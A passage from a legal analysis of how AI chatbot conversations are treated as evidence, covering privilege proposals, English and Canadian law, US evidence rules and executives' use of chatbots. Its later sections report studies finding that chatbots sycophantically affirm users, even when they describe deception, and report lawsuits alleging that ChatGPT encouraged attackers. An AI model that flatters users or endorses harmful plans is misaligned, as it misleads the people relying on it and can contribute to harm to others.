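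The text does not state who could waive the privilege, whether the provider could claim it, or whether a user would lose it by showing the chat to a friend. Its reference to human professionals may have been enough to bring in the usual exceptions, including the one for crime and fraud. Kolodin said he wanted to give courts a chance to develop the law.

A state privilege would not have helped Heppner, even if he had been prosecuted in Arizona, because federal criminal cases follow federal privilege law under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. State privileges apply in federal court mainly to civil claims governed by state law.

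### Five designs and three disputes

Altman's phrase could cover several laws that would produce different results. Suppose a finance director is suspected of fraud after asking a chatbot how to hide losses from investors. In a second hypothetical case, a custody dispute, a woman's former husband wants the chats in which she discussed her depression. In a third, victims of a violent attack sue a provider, alleging that its chatbot encouraged the attacker, who has since died.

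| Design | Fraud suspect | Patient | Lawsuit against the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute privilege for all chats | Prosecutors lose even the chats that planned the fraud | Protected | Victims may never see the attacker's chats |
| Privilege for health or legal topics | Depends on what advice he wanted and on any fraud exception | Protected, if the chats count as health advice | May hide chats about the attacker's mental health |
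| Bar on obtaining chats from providers, but not from users | Prosecutors can use copies on his devices | Her former husband can request the chats from her | Blocks the victims unless the law exempts such suits |
| Warrant requirement | Prosecutors can get the chats with a warrant | No effect on a private opponent | No effect on the victims, but may restrict regulators |
| Duty of confidentiality on providers | Available under a court's supervision | The provider cannot sell or volunteer the chats, but a court can order production | Available under a court's supervision |

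An absolute privilege would cause serious problems in lawsuits against AI providers. Roth and Wexler cite a 1998 Supreme Court decision that attorney-client privilege survives the client's death. If an AI privilege also survived death, people suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting might have needed permission from the representative of the shooter's estate to use the shooter's chat logs. A legislature could exempt lawsuits against providers, but the exemption would have to cover victims who had never used the chatbot. It would also need some protection for unrelated users whose chats the plaintiffs wanted for comparison.

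The patient has the best claim to a privilege, because her situation is closest to the one in *Jaffee*. A bar on requests to providers would hardly help her, since her former husband can request the chats from her directly. Without a privilege, she would depend on the judge's willingness to read the chats privately and release only those that concerned the child's safety. Of the five designs, a duty of confidentiality does the least damage to the fraud case and the suit against the provider. Adding a narrow health privilege, with an exception for suits against providers, would cover most of what that duty leaves unprotected. Neither measure would stop the engineer from getting her manager's chats.

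### A warrant rule in Congress

A bill before Congress, the People-First Chatbot Act (H.R. 9619), combines a warrant requirement with duties on providers. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, both Democrats, introduced it on July 9, 2026, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026). The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee the same day, according to wtfvote.us' *To require artificial intelligence chatbot providers to provide data privacy and security* (2026). If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

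The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) would require a government entity to get a warrant under section 2518 of the federal criminal code, which governs wiretaps, before it could compel a provider to hand over chats. To issue one, a judge must find, among other things, that ordinary investigative methods have failed, are unlikely to work or are too dangerous. Investigators who could prove the finance director's fraud from bank records might therefore not get his chats from the provider, though they could still search his phone under an ordinary warrant.

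EPIC, which helped write the model for the bill, describes it more broadly, saying that it "prevents companies from providing law enforcement access to chat logs without a warrant" (EPIC, 2026). The clause restricts what the government may compel. It does not forbid a provider from volunteering a chat, as OpenAI did in the Florida threats case, and it does not mention subpoenas from private litigants.

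The bill would also limit retention to five years unless the law requires longer. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill, allows ten. Users could download their chats in a readable format, which would make it easier to comply with a discovery request. They could also have their chats deleted. The deletion clause has no express exception for litigation, but a user who had a duty to preserve chats could not use the right to delete them as a defence to spoliation.

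The bill would bar providers from saying that a user's chats are confidential, which could weaken claims to the existing privileges. The ban is meant to prevent false reassurance, and Robbins also wants regulators to punish misleading claims of that kind. But the ban makes no exception for a service that does keep chats confidential, so an opponent could cite the provider's silence as evidence that the user had no reason to expect confidentiality.

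### England and Wales

English law has two forms of legal professional privilege. Legal advice privilege resembles attorney-client privilege, while litigation privilege protects confidential material made for the dominant purpose of litigation, including some exchanges with non-lawyers.

Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court, considered how legal professional privilege might apply to chatbots in a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026). He had asked the public version of ChatGPT whether he could sue a builder for breaking his window. It discussed negligence, contract and the small claims track, then offered to give a more precise view if he supplied more facts. He observed that the whole exchange would have been privileged if it had been with a lawyer.

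Anyone who wanted to extend the privilege to ChatGPT would first have to deal with *Prudential*, a 2013 decision in which the UK Supreme Court refused to extend it to tax advice from accountants. Birss took no position on whether the law should change, but he mentioned that Parliament protected advice from patent agents by statute after an attempt in the 1980s to get the courts to do so had failed. That history suggests that a British AI privilege would also have to come from Parliament.

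A privilege claim can also fail for lack of confidentiality. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), decided in November 2025, an immigration adviser admitted putting emails to clients and Home Office decision letters into ChatGPT. The tribunal remarked that putting such material into an "open-source" tool like ChatGPT places it "on the internet in the public domain" and waives privilege. It contrasted ChatGPT with Microsoft Copilot, which it called a closed tool. The Law Gazette explains that "open-source" here means public consumer tools, although the term normally describes software with published code.

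Osborne Clarke, a law firm, calls the Upper Tribunal's remark the first direct comment on the subject by an English court or tribunal. It is weak authority because the hearing was about lawyers who had cited invented cases, no opponent was asking for the uploaded documents, and the High Court does not have to follow the Upper Tribunal. Text typed into ChatGPT also does not ordinarily appear on the public internet, and the remark leaves open how an adviser could give up a privilege that belongs to the client. Birss said there might be "more to be said" about the facts, but that nobody could assume such chats were confidential. Official guidance similarly tells judges to treat anything they enter into a public chatbot as "published to all the world", according to Carter Camerons' *The court gave privilege and the court has taken privilege away*.

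A litigant could argue for a narrower rule. Solicitors Journal's *The Serendipity Centre Ltd v Tinson* reports a ruling, not about AI, that a document must be confidential as against the person from whom a party wants to withhold it. A chat that OpenAI can read may still be confidential as against the user's opponent. This argument would help someone preparing for litigation more than someone seeking legal advice from the chatbot itself, because *Prudential* would still be an obstacle to claiming privilege for that advice.

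A chat outside these privileges is open to disclosure, the English counterpart of discovery. The civil rules define a document as anything that records information, and standard disclosure includes documents that harm a party's own case. A dispute like Krafton's would probably go to the Business and Property Courts, where parties must disclose the adverse documents they know about. In May 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary announced on its *Chancellor of the High Court* page that a working group was considering how to simplify those courts' disclosure rules.

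People who upload documents to a chatbot also risk breaching data protection law. The Upper Tribunal said that lawyers who put confidential documents into public tools should be referred to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator. The adviser accepted that he had committed a data breach and would have to tell his clients.

### Canada

Rulings from other countries are hard to find. At the end of May 2026, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin held nine decisions on access to AI prompts and related material, eight of them American and one from the Upper Tribunal. He describes it as a work in progress, so courts in Canada and the EU may have ruled even though it lists no cases from either. The discussion of Canada and the EU below applies general law to chats.

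Canadian litigants may be in a stronger position than Heppner was. In *Blank v. Canada* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada explained that litigation privilege protects people whether or not they have a lawyer, and that confidentiality is not essential to it. The company would therefore gain less by quoting ChatGPT's privacy policy. The document's dominant purpose must still be preparation for litigation, a description that would fit the engineer's outline of her claim well but not her manager's chat about dismissing her.

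Canadian judges can also recognise a new privilege case by case. They ask whether the communication began in confidence, whether confidence is essential to the relationship, whether the community ought to foster that relationship, and whether disclosure would do more harm than good. In *M. (A.) v. Ryan* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that let a defendant's lawyers and experts see some of a patient's psychiatric records but kept them from the defendant. A judge could use the same method for the woman in the custody case. The test still depends on a relationship, so Robbins's first objection would come up in Canada too.

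Canada's federal privacy statute allows companies to disclose personal information without consent to comply with a subpoena, warrant or court order, so privacy law would not block such a request for chatbot logs.

### Germany and the European Union

German civil courts have no general discovery stage. A judge may order a party or an outsider to produce a document only if one of the parties has referred to it, so the engineer could not demand every chat about her in the hope of finding something useful. She would first need to know, or have good reason to believe, that a particular conversation existed.

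The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) might help an employee find out what her manager has typed into a chatbot about her. It gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them, and prompts that name her contain such data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a dental patient could have a first copy of his records free of charge even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. The employer could still withhold parts to protect other people's rights.

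As Robbins notes, the GDPR does not create an evidentiary privilege. It also lets an organisation refuse to erase data that it needs for legal claims, but it does affect how judges order production. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a Swedish building dispute in which one side wanted a register of workers' hours, the Court of Justice held that national judges must weigh the interests of the people named in a document and order disclosure of no more personal data than the case needs. A European judge asked to order production of 20 million conversations from people outside the case would have to apply that test, and would probably take more interest than Wang did in OpenAI's offer to search for the relevant ones first.

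Charlotin records that in March 2026 a federal court in Kansas barred the parties in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* from putting any discovery material into open AI tools, partly because of concerns about the GDPR. The court allowed them to use closed tools.

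## Getting a chat admitted and deciding what it proves

Suppose the company finds a copy of the manager's February 28 chat in its archive, hands it to the engineer's lawyer, and the case goes to trial in a US federal court. The lawyer must persuade the judge to let the jury see it. Few published rulings cover this step for chatbot logs, so lawyers mostly rely on rules written with letters, emails and recordings in mind. Under those rules, the engineer can usually show the jury the manager's prompts, as well as the chatbot's answers if she offers them to show what he read. Using an answer to prove that its contents are true is much harder. Even an easily admitted prompt may have several possible meanings.

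### Relevance and unfair prejudice

Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low bar for relevance, and a question about how to dismiss the engineer, typed two weeks before her dismissal, clearly meets it.

To use the chatbot's answers as evidence of what the manager knew, a party must also show that he read them. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that proposes changes to the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that a statement offered to prove someone's state of mind matters only if that person heard it. The same reasoning applies to reading a chatbot's answer. The log often settles this, because a user who argues with an answer must have read it. It is less certain that he read the last answer in a conversation, since he may have closed the window before it finished. The judge only has to decide that a reasonable jury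 could find that he read it.

Under Rule 403, the judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Chats often raise this problem because people wander from subject to subject. If the manager spent ten minutes telling the chatbot about his drinking before he mentioned the engineer, the judge would probably order the lawyers to cut the part about his drinking.

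Jurors may also treat the chatbot as an expert. If it told the manager that firing the engineer would be illegal, they may take that as a statement of the law, which only the judge can give them. She can instruct them to consider the answer only as evidence of what the manager had read. If she doubts that they can follow that instruction, she can exclude the answer or have the lawyers agree on a neutral summary. A judge sitting without a jury, as in the Krafton trial, has less reason to worry about this.

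### Authentication

The standard for authentication is also low. Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the chat genuine. If the manager denies typing the prompts, the engineer's lawyer can point to details in them that few other people knew, or to phrases he repeated in an email the next morning.

The copy affects how much work this takes.

| Copy | How to authenticate it | What the other side can still argue |
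|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Testimony from the person who took it, or from the user | Someone altered the words or left out the lines before and after |
| User's export | Testimony from the user, or a technician's certificate that the copy matches the original file | The user edited the file, or deleted chats before requesting it |
| Record from the provider or the employer's administrator | A certificate from someone who knows how the system keeps its records | Somebody else was using the account |

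The certificates come from Rules 902(13) and 902(14), which let a party authenticate electronic records without calling a live witness if it gives the other side notice and a chance to object. Rule 902(13) covers records that a reliable system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which a technician usually checks by comparing hashes. A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the file since the technician copied it. If the user rewrote a prompt in a text editor before the technician copied the file, the hash would match the rewritten version, so the original conversations should stay in the account after an export.

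A record from the provider is the hardest to dispute, but civil litigants can rarely get one, for the same reasons that it is hard to subpoena OpenAI. In a criminal case, the provider can certify what it discloses under a warrant. The engineer's best substitute is a certificate from the administrator of her employer's archive.

A certificate under Rule 902(13) must state that the system "produces an accurate result". For a chatbot, this should mean that the system recorded the conversation faithfully, whatever the quality of the advice. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the complaint that Rule 901(b)(9), which has the same test, confuses authentication with reliability. The committee's notes on Rule 902(13) make clear that the other side can still object that certified information is unreliable.

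If the engineer has only a screenshot, the company may say it is fake, because anyone can change the words on a web page with the browser's built-in tools before taking the screenshot. The company would need some sign that this particular screenshot was false, such as an export with different wording, and not just a general warning that fakes are easy to make. Furman cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how to fake a text message because nothing connected it to the defendant's case.

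Furman's committee has drafted a stricter rule for deepfakes and is keeping it in reserve. If a party produced evidence that generative AI had fabricated an item, the other side would have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The problem seems rare in court so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake. The draft rule would cover a fake conversation written by a chatbot, but probably not a screenshot altered without AI.

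### The user's prompts as hearsay

Many prompts are not hearsay because they assert nothing. "How do I dismiss someone?", for example, makes no claim that could be true or false. Other questions contain an assertion, such as "How do I hide the real reason for dismissing someone?", which implies that the real reason differs from the stated one. Someone suing a company can usually offer both kinds of prompt from its employees, because the hearsay rule exempts statements by an opposing party's employees.

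The company cannot use that exemption to offer the manager's prompts in its own favour. It would need a hearsay exception, and the most useful is Rule 803(3), which covers statements about what someone intends or feels at the time. "I want to treat her fairly" might qualify, but a prompt claiming that he had warned her twice the year before would not, because the company would be using his memory of the warnings to prove that he gave them.

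Chats by people outside the company are harder to use as evidence. Suppose a technician who has left the company tells a chatbot that the manager wanted the engineer gone, then testifies that he never heard any such thing. The engineer's lawyer can confront him with the chat to damage his credibility. Under the older version of Rule 801(d)(1)(A), jurors could generally treat the chat as proof of what the manager wanted only if the technician had made the statement under oath, and chatbot users are not under oath. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recorded that an amendment making the earlier inconsistent statements of all testifying witnesses admissible was due to take effect on December 1, 2026. Under the amendment, the chat could also help prove what the manager wanted.

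A prompt may also repeat what someone else said. R.K.C., the teenager who sued four social media companies, typed his father's remark about a million-dollar settlement into ChatGPT. The companies could offer the prompt as R.K.C.'s own statement, but they needed a separate justification for his father's words. They could have argued that they were using the remark only to show what R.K.C. had heard, and therefore what he might have hoped to gain from the lawsuit. The case ended before a jury could decide how much weight to give the remark.

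### The chatbot's answers

The hearsay rule doesn't cover a chatbot's answers because a chatbot is not a person. Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (reported in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would normally keep it out.

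Bellin would expand the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI. Judges could then use the existing exceptions to decide which answers to admit. Furman's committee considers hearsay a poor fit, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine a chatbot. The objection is fair, but Bellin's proposal would at least stop a witness from passing on a chatbot's opinion as fact.

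The choice between these approaches would make little difference to most workplace disputes. If the chatbot warned the manager about retaliation, the engineer would use the warning to show the jury that he read it and went ahead. She does not need to prove that the warning was legally correct. A warning used for that purpose would not be hearsay even if it came from a human colleague.

If the manager pasted the chatbot's plan into an email to human resources and wrote "let's do this", the engineer can also argue that he adopted the chatbot's words as his own. The company could then no longer dismiss them as machine output.

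### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers a chatbot's answer as true and the answer is an opinion that normally requires an expert. Human experts must satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the 2025 proposal would have applied the same requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness. Otherwise, a party could avoid Rule 702 by having someone who knew nothing about the system bring a printout of its answer to court.

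The committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether a party should always need an expert. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require advance notice. The redraft would ordinarily require a party to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

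The redraft is not in force, and the committee decided not to seek another round of comments on it yet. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated in May 2026 that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

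Until then, judges have to use the existing rules. If an expert relies on a chatbot, Rule 702 already applies and the other side can question the expert about it. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026) describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help create his report. If an ordinary witness repeats a chatbot's answer, Rule 702 does not clearly apply, but the judge can still exclude the answer as misleading under Rule 403 or treat it as expert opinion presented as ordinary testimony.

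Most legal advice from a chatbot would be inadmissible as proof of the law, however well the system had scored in tests, because judges do not usually let even human experts tell the jury whether a dismissal was lawful. Rule 707 would matter more for a chatbot's answer about engineering, medicine or lost earnings.

### Completeness

If a lawyer reads out only the chatbot's phrase "minimise retaliation exposure", Rule 106 lets the other side insist that the jury hear at the same time any other part of the chat that fairness requires. Since a 2023 amendment, the other side can do this even if the missing part would otherwise be hearsay. The company could require the engineer's lawyer to read the prompt that led to the phrase, and perhaps the manager's reply rejecting it.

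The missing part can come from another conversation. If the manager told the chatbot the next day that he had decided to keep the engineer, showing the jury only the first chat would be unfair. But the company cannot use Rule 106 to bring in months of friendly remarks about her, because those remarks do not correct a misleading impression left by the lines her lawyer read.

Rule 106 refers to a "statement", and a chatbot's answers are not statements under the hearsay rules. A lawyer might therefore argue that Rule 106 doesn't cover them. The argument would probably fail, since judges also have a general power to control the order in which evidence comes in.

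None of this helps if the missing text no longer exists. When the sellers in the Krafton case asked for the chief executive's original queries, the company replied that they "no longer exist", according to the law firm Potomac Law.

### Five lines from one chat

Suppose the manager's chat of February 28 contains the five lines below. The rulings shown are likely if the engineer is suing only the company and has already authenticated the chat.

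| Line | Who offers it, and why | Objection | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager writes that an engineer has reported a faulty valve and delayed a shipment, and asks how to let her go without trouble | The engineer, to show that the report was his motive | Hearsay; he was only exploring options | Admitted as a statement by the company's employee; the jury decides what he meant |
| The chatbot answers that firing her soon after a safety report could be unlawful retaliation | The engineer, to show that he knew of the risk | The jury will treat it as legal advice | Admitted with an instruction that it does not prove the law |
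| The manager replies that he wants to be fair and asks about severance pay | The company, to show good faith | Hearsay, and self-serving | Probably admitted, as a statement of his intentions or to complete the first two lines |
| The manager adds that a technician told him the valve was fine | The company, to prove that it was fine | The technician's remark is hearsay | Excluded for that purpose, but perhaps admitted to show what the manager had heard |
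| The chatbot reads the test figures he has pasted in and answers that the valve is probably sound | The company, to prove that there was no fault | Nobody has shown that the method is reliable | Probably excluded without an expert |

Rule 707 addresses only the last line. If the company wants to prove that the valve was sound, it should call an engineer who has examined the valve. The company could instead offer the chatbot's answer to show why the manager believed the report was wrong, and the answer doesn't have to be correct for that purpose.

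That might be a mistake, because laws that protect employees who report safety faults often cover honest, reasonable reports that turn out to be wrong. If one of those laws applies, the manager's doubts about the valve are not much of a defence. Worse for the company, the line shows he was checking her safety report in the same conversation in which he was planning her dismissal. The line about severance has a similar drawback. He may have meant to be fair, but he seems to have already decided she would leave.

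### What a prompt shows about intent

Once the chat is in evidence, the jury has to decide who typed it. Provider records can identify the account but not who was using it, since families share tablets and colleagues leave computers unlocked. In the Massachusetts loan dispute, Earl Shealy's girlfriend typed the prompts about his case. The surrounding text often helps identify the user, for example if it mentions a meeting that only the manager attended.

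Even when it is clear who wrote a chat, it may not be clear why. A manager may ask about a dismissal to prepare for a training course, for example. A hypothetical question is more revealing if it contains real details, and even more so if the user then does what he asked about. That is why Krafton's conduct after its chief executive's chats mattered so much as evidence of motive.

A prompt can have two plausible meanings, as in the prosecution of Jonathan Rinderknecht. Prosecutors accused him of starting a fire near Los Angeles on January 1, 2025, that smouldered and flared up days later as the Palisades Fire. According to the criminal complaint, he asked ChatGPT that night whether someone is at fault if a fire starts because of their cigarettes, and it answered yes. The investigators thought he was trying to create evidence of an innocent explanation, but a man who feared he had started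 a fire by accident might ask the same question.

The complaint also mentioned a picture of a burning forest and fleeing people that he had asked ChatGPT to create months earlier. The picture is weaker evidence than the question about cigarettes, because plenty of people ask for pictures of disasters and the request had no obvious connection to the place or time of the fire. The defence could reasonably argue under Rule 403 that the picture might lead jurors to convict him for having morbid tastes.

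The Palisades Fire suspect's first trial ended in a mistrial in June 2026, with 10 jurors favoring acquittal, according to AP's *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty* (2026). A second jury convicted him of arson that November for starting the blaze that became the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people, according to Scripps News' *Man accused of sparking deadly Palisades Fire found guilty of arson* (2026). Jurors do not give reasons for a verdict, so we cannot tell from the outcomes what part the chats played, if any.

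In a lawsuit against the provider, the important question may be what the company knew rather than what the user intended. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

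If the case reaches trial, she could offer the gunman's prompts to show what information OpenAI had received, and ChatGPT's answers to show how the product behaved. Neither use depends on the messages being true, so the prompts would not be hearsay for that purpose, even though the gunman is not a party to her lawsuit. But she would still have to persuade the jury that someone at OpenAI knew about the prompts or should have known, and a message on a company's server is much weaker proof of knowledge than one an employee has read.

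### What an answer shows about the plan

The company may instead want to argue from the chat that the manager asked for advice and received a reply approving his plan. That could help show that he honestly thought the dismissal was acceptable, but it is poor evidence that the plan was sound or lawful.

One reason is that a user can keep trying until he gets the answer he wants. ChatGPT users can edit a prompt or ask for a new answer, and the screen then shows one version at a time. A screenshot of an approving answer may therefore omit several earlier warnings. An export may include the discarded versions, so the engineer's lawyer should check for them before accepting that the manager relied on the last answer. If the manager asked five times and kept the only favourable reply, the jury may reasonably conclude that he already knew the plan was risky.

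The chatbot's answer may also depend on text outside the conversation. Some chatbots store facts about the user or draw on earlier chats. If the manager had complained in January that the engineer was difficult, the chatbot's February answer might have favored the manager for no reason visible in that chat. Users can also set standing instructions, such as a request for short answers without legal warnings. Potomac Law recommends that litigation holds cover these custom instructions and the system prompts, which are the operator's instructions to the chatbot. Without them, an expert cannot properly assess why the chatbot answered as it did.

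The manager can get a favourable answer without meaning to, by describing the dispute from his side. He might ask the chatbot to confirm that a struggling team needs a change, without mentioning the safety report. Research suggests that chatbots tend to agree in such situations. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described manipulation or deception. In experiments with 1,604 participants, agreeable answers made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet participants rated those answers as better.

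*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is even more relevant to a dispute with two sides, because it gave models descriptions of moral conflicts from each person's point of view. In 48% of cases, the models reassured both the person at fault and the person wronged. The engineer and her manager could therefore each bring to court a chat in which the same chatbot agreed with them. The studies were mostly about personal conflicts, not employment law, and newer models may behave differently. But they give a jury good reason to ask what the manager told the chatbot before it approved his plan.

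The date and model version can matter too. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. An approving answer from that week is particularly suspect. An expert who tested a later version of ChatGPT might get a much more cautious reply and wrongly conclude that the manager had altered his log.

Jurors can also misread a chatbot's warning. Potomac Law cautions that even a neutral question can be risky, since acting against the answer may later look "knowing and willful". That inference can be wrong, because chatbots attach warnings to many harmless plans, and a manager who gets one may check with a lawyer, learn that the risk is small and go ahead in good faith. To prove that, the company might have to disclose the lawyer's advice and give up its privilege.

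## Deciding when executives should consult a chatbot

A chatbot's advice is probably worth the legal risk for most business decisions, since few of them end in a lawsuit. The risk is that a chatbot's warning can later look like proof that an executive knew of a danger and went ahead anyway. When the question is about a particular person or company that may sue, a lawyer is usually the better adviser, if the executive's company can afford one.

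### How often executives use chatbots

The largest independent survey covers nearly 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Three central banks and Macquarie University collected the answers between November 2025 and January 2026. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of the executives used AI in a typical week, but for only about an hour and a half on average.

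Knowledge at Wharton's *How Are Companies Using Gen AI in 2025?* (2025) reports higher figures from a survey by Wharton and the marketing consultancy GBK Collective. Of about 800 senior leaders at large US companies surveyed in June and July 2025, 82% used AI weekly and 46% daily.

Neither survey shows how often the answers influenced a decision. IBM asked more than 2,000 chief executives a question closer to this, and 64% said they were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input, according to Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many had used such input, and IBM has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI.

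Company directors have also taken up chatbots quickly. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports that, in a survey of 104 directors of US public companies, 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. It also found that 49% had heard of board members using consumer tools for this work. In OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey*, the share of directors who had not used AI fell from 31% to 10% in a year. The Diligent Institute, Corporate Board Member's survey partner, belongs to a company that sells board software, as does the sponsor of OnBoard's survey.

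Directors seem to use chatbots mostly for reading and writing. The business school NHH surveyed Norwegian boards in January and February 2026 for *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (2026) and found that 43% had used AI to draft communications, but only 20% to assess risks and 19% to plan for different scenarios. The survey did not count conversations like the one in which Krafton's chief executive asked a chatbot how to avoid an earnout.

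### Five ways to get advice

An executive with a difficult decision can do without advice, ask a chatbot in one of three ways, or ask a person.

| Choice | Usefulness | Record | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | The executive may miss a risk or a better option | The executive's own emails and notes | None for those emails and notes |
| Consumer account | Fast and cheap, but the chatbot may be wrong or too agreeable | A full log, which the company may be unable to find or save | Weakest |
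| Business account | Similar, and usually safer for company documents | A full log that the company can search and keep | The contract limits what the provider may do, but an opponent can still request the log |
| Business account, at a lawyer's direction | Good for organising facts, but slower | A full log and the lawyer's instructions | Best claim to privilege for a chat by a non-lawyer, though untested |
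| Human adviser | Can ask what the executive left out, but is slow and expensive | Emails, notes and the adviser's memory | Strong for a lawyer's legal advice, usually none for a colleague or consultant |

An executive's reasoning can still reach court if the executive avoids chatbots. In the Krafton case, a colleague's Slack messages to the chief executive became evidence too. A phone call leaves no transcript, but an opponent can question both people about it under oath unless the call was privileged.

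A business account is usually a better choice than a consumer account, mainly because the company can control the log. Whether a business account helps a claim of privilege is still untested.

### Secret use and careful use

Using a personal account that the company does not know about, or deleting the chat afterwards, can do more damage in court than an awkward question in an ordinary log. An executive can explain an awkward question, and the rest of the conversation may support the explanation. If the chat is gone, the judge may presume that its contents were damaging, as the Delaware court did with the missing Signal messages in the WWE case.

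Even talking about deleting chats can cause legal trouble. *The CEO's Chatbot History At Trial* (Levine and Medina, 2026) describes a message that one of the *Subnautica* studio's founders sent the other two leaders on the day Krafton fired them. He suggested they check their company ChatGPT accounts "to make sure there's nothing incriminating there". Krafton, whose own chief executive had deleted chats, argued that this was spoliation. The founder may only have wanted to know what Krafton would find, but his wording gave the company an argument it would not otherwise have had.

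A log can also help the person who wrote it. Suppose a director preparing to vote on a merger asks a chatbot for the strongest arguments against it and for questions to ask the bankers, then asks the bankers those questions at the meeting. If stockholders later claim that she approved the deal without thinking, the log and the minutes are good evidence that she thought about it. *Managing AI Governance Risks as U.S. Courts Expand Scrutiny of Corporate Decision-Making*, by the law firm Kobre & Kim, makes a similar point about Krafton, observing that prompts and outputs could "either support or undermine" each side's account of good faith.

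The log would be much weaker evidence without the questions at the meeting. Anyone can type balanced questions for a judge to read later, so a careful log is persuasive mainly when the person's conduct matches it.

If a director's lawyer told her to use the chatbot, privilege may allow her to withhold the log. But she generally cannot use the helpful parts in her defence and keep the rest secret.

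### The business judgment rule

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts apply the business judgment rule. They presume that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. Stockholders can overcome this presumption by showing, for example, that directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. Otherwise the judge reviews how the directors decided, not whether they were right. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) stresses that a decision that looks mistaken in hindsight is not in itself evidence of bad faith.

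The rule can protect a decision to dismiss someone. In *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that directors had acted in good faith when they suspended and then dismissed a chief executive, and it entered judgment for them. Krafton could not rely on the same deference, because its contract allowed it to fire the studio's leaders only for Cause. The law firm Alston & Bird describes the chats as central to showing that Krafton deliberately breached the contract and did not make a "good-faith business judgment", though good faith would not have excused the breach.

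For a director, a chat that reveals a bad motive is much more dangerous than one that shows carelessness. Many Delaware companies have charters that spare directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but the law does not allow this protection to cover disloyalty or bad faith. Goodwin's *When the Safe Harbor Is Not Safe* (2026) gives the example of *Dodiya v. Franklin*, a suit over the sale of Whole Earth Brands. In August 2026 the court dismissed the gross negligence claims against the directors without conflicts because the company's charter protected them, but two directors with conflicts still had to face claims of disloyalty.

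A director who believed a chatbot's inaccurate summary of a merger agreement would therefore probably not have to pay damages, but a director who asked it how to get the board to approve the merger without revealing that the buyer had offered her a job would not have that protection.

### Whether directors can rely on a chatbot's answer

Directors cannot check everything themselves, so Delaware law lets them rely on others. Under section 141(e), part of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on the company's records, or on information presented to the company by its officers, employees or board committees. The protection also covers information from "any other person", if that person was selected with reasonable care on the company's behalf and the director reasonably believes the subject is within their expert competence.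 The section covers only members of the board and its committees, so a chief executive who isn't a director cannot use it.

No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's answer qualifies under section 141(e). A chatbot is not an officer or an employee, but a director could argue that it is another "person", because section 141(b) requires directors to be a "natural person" and section 141(e) omits "natural". That difference suggests that the adviser can be a company, such as an accounting firm, but not that it can be software.

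The director would struggle to argue instead that the provider is the adviser if the provider warns users not to treat its chatbot as a lawyer, because that makes it hard to call the chatbot's answer an expert legal opinion from the provider. And if the director asked on her own account, nobody presented the answer to the company or selected the adviser on its behalf.

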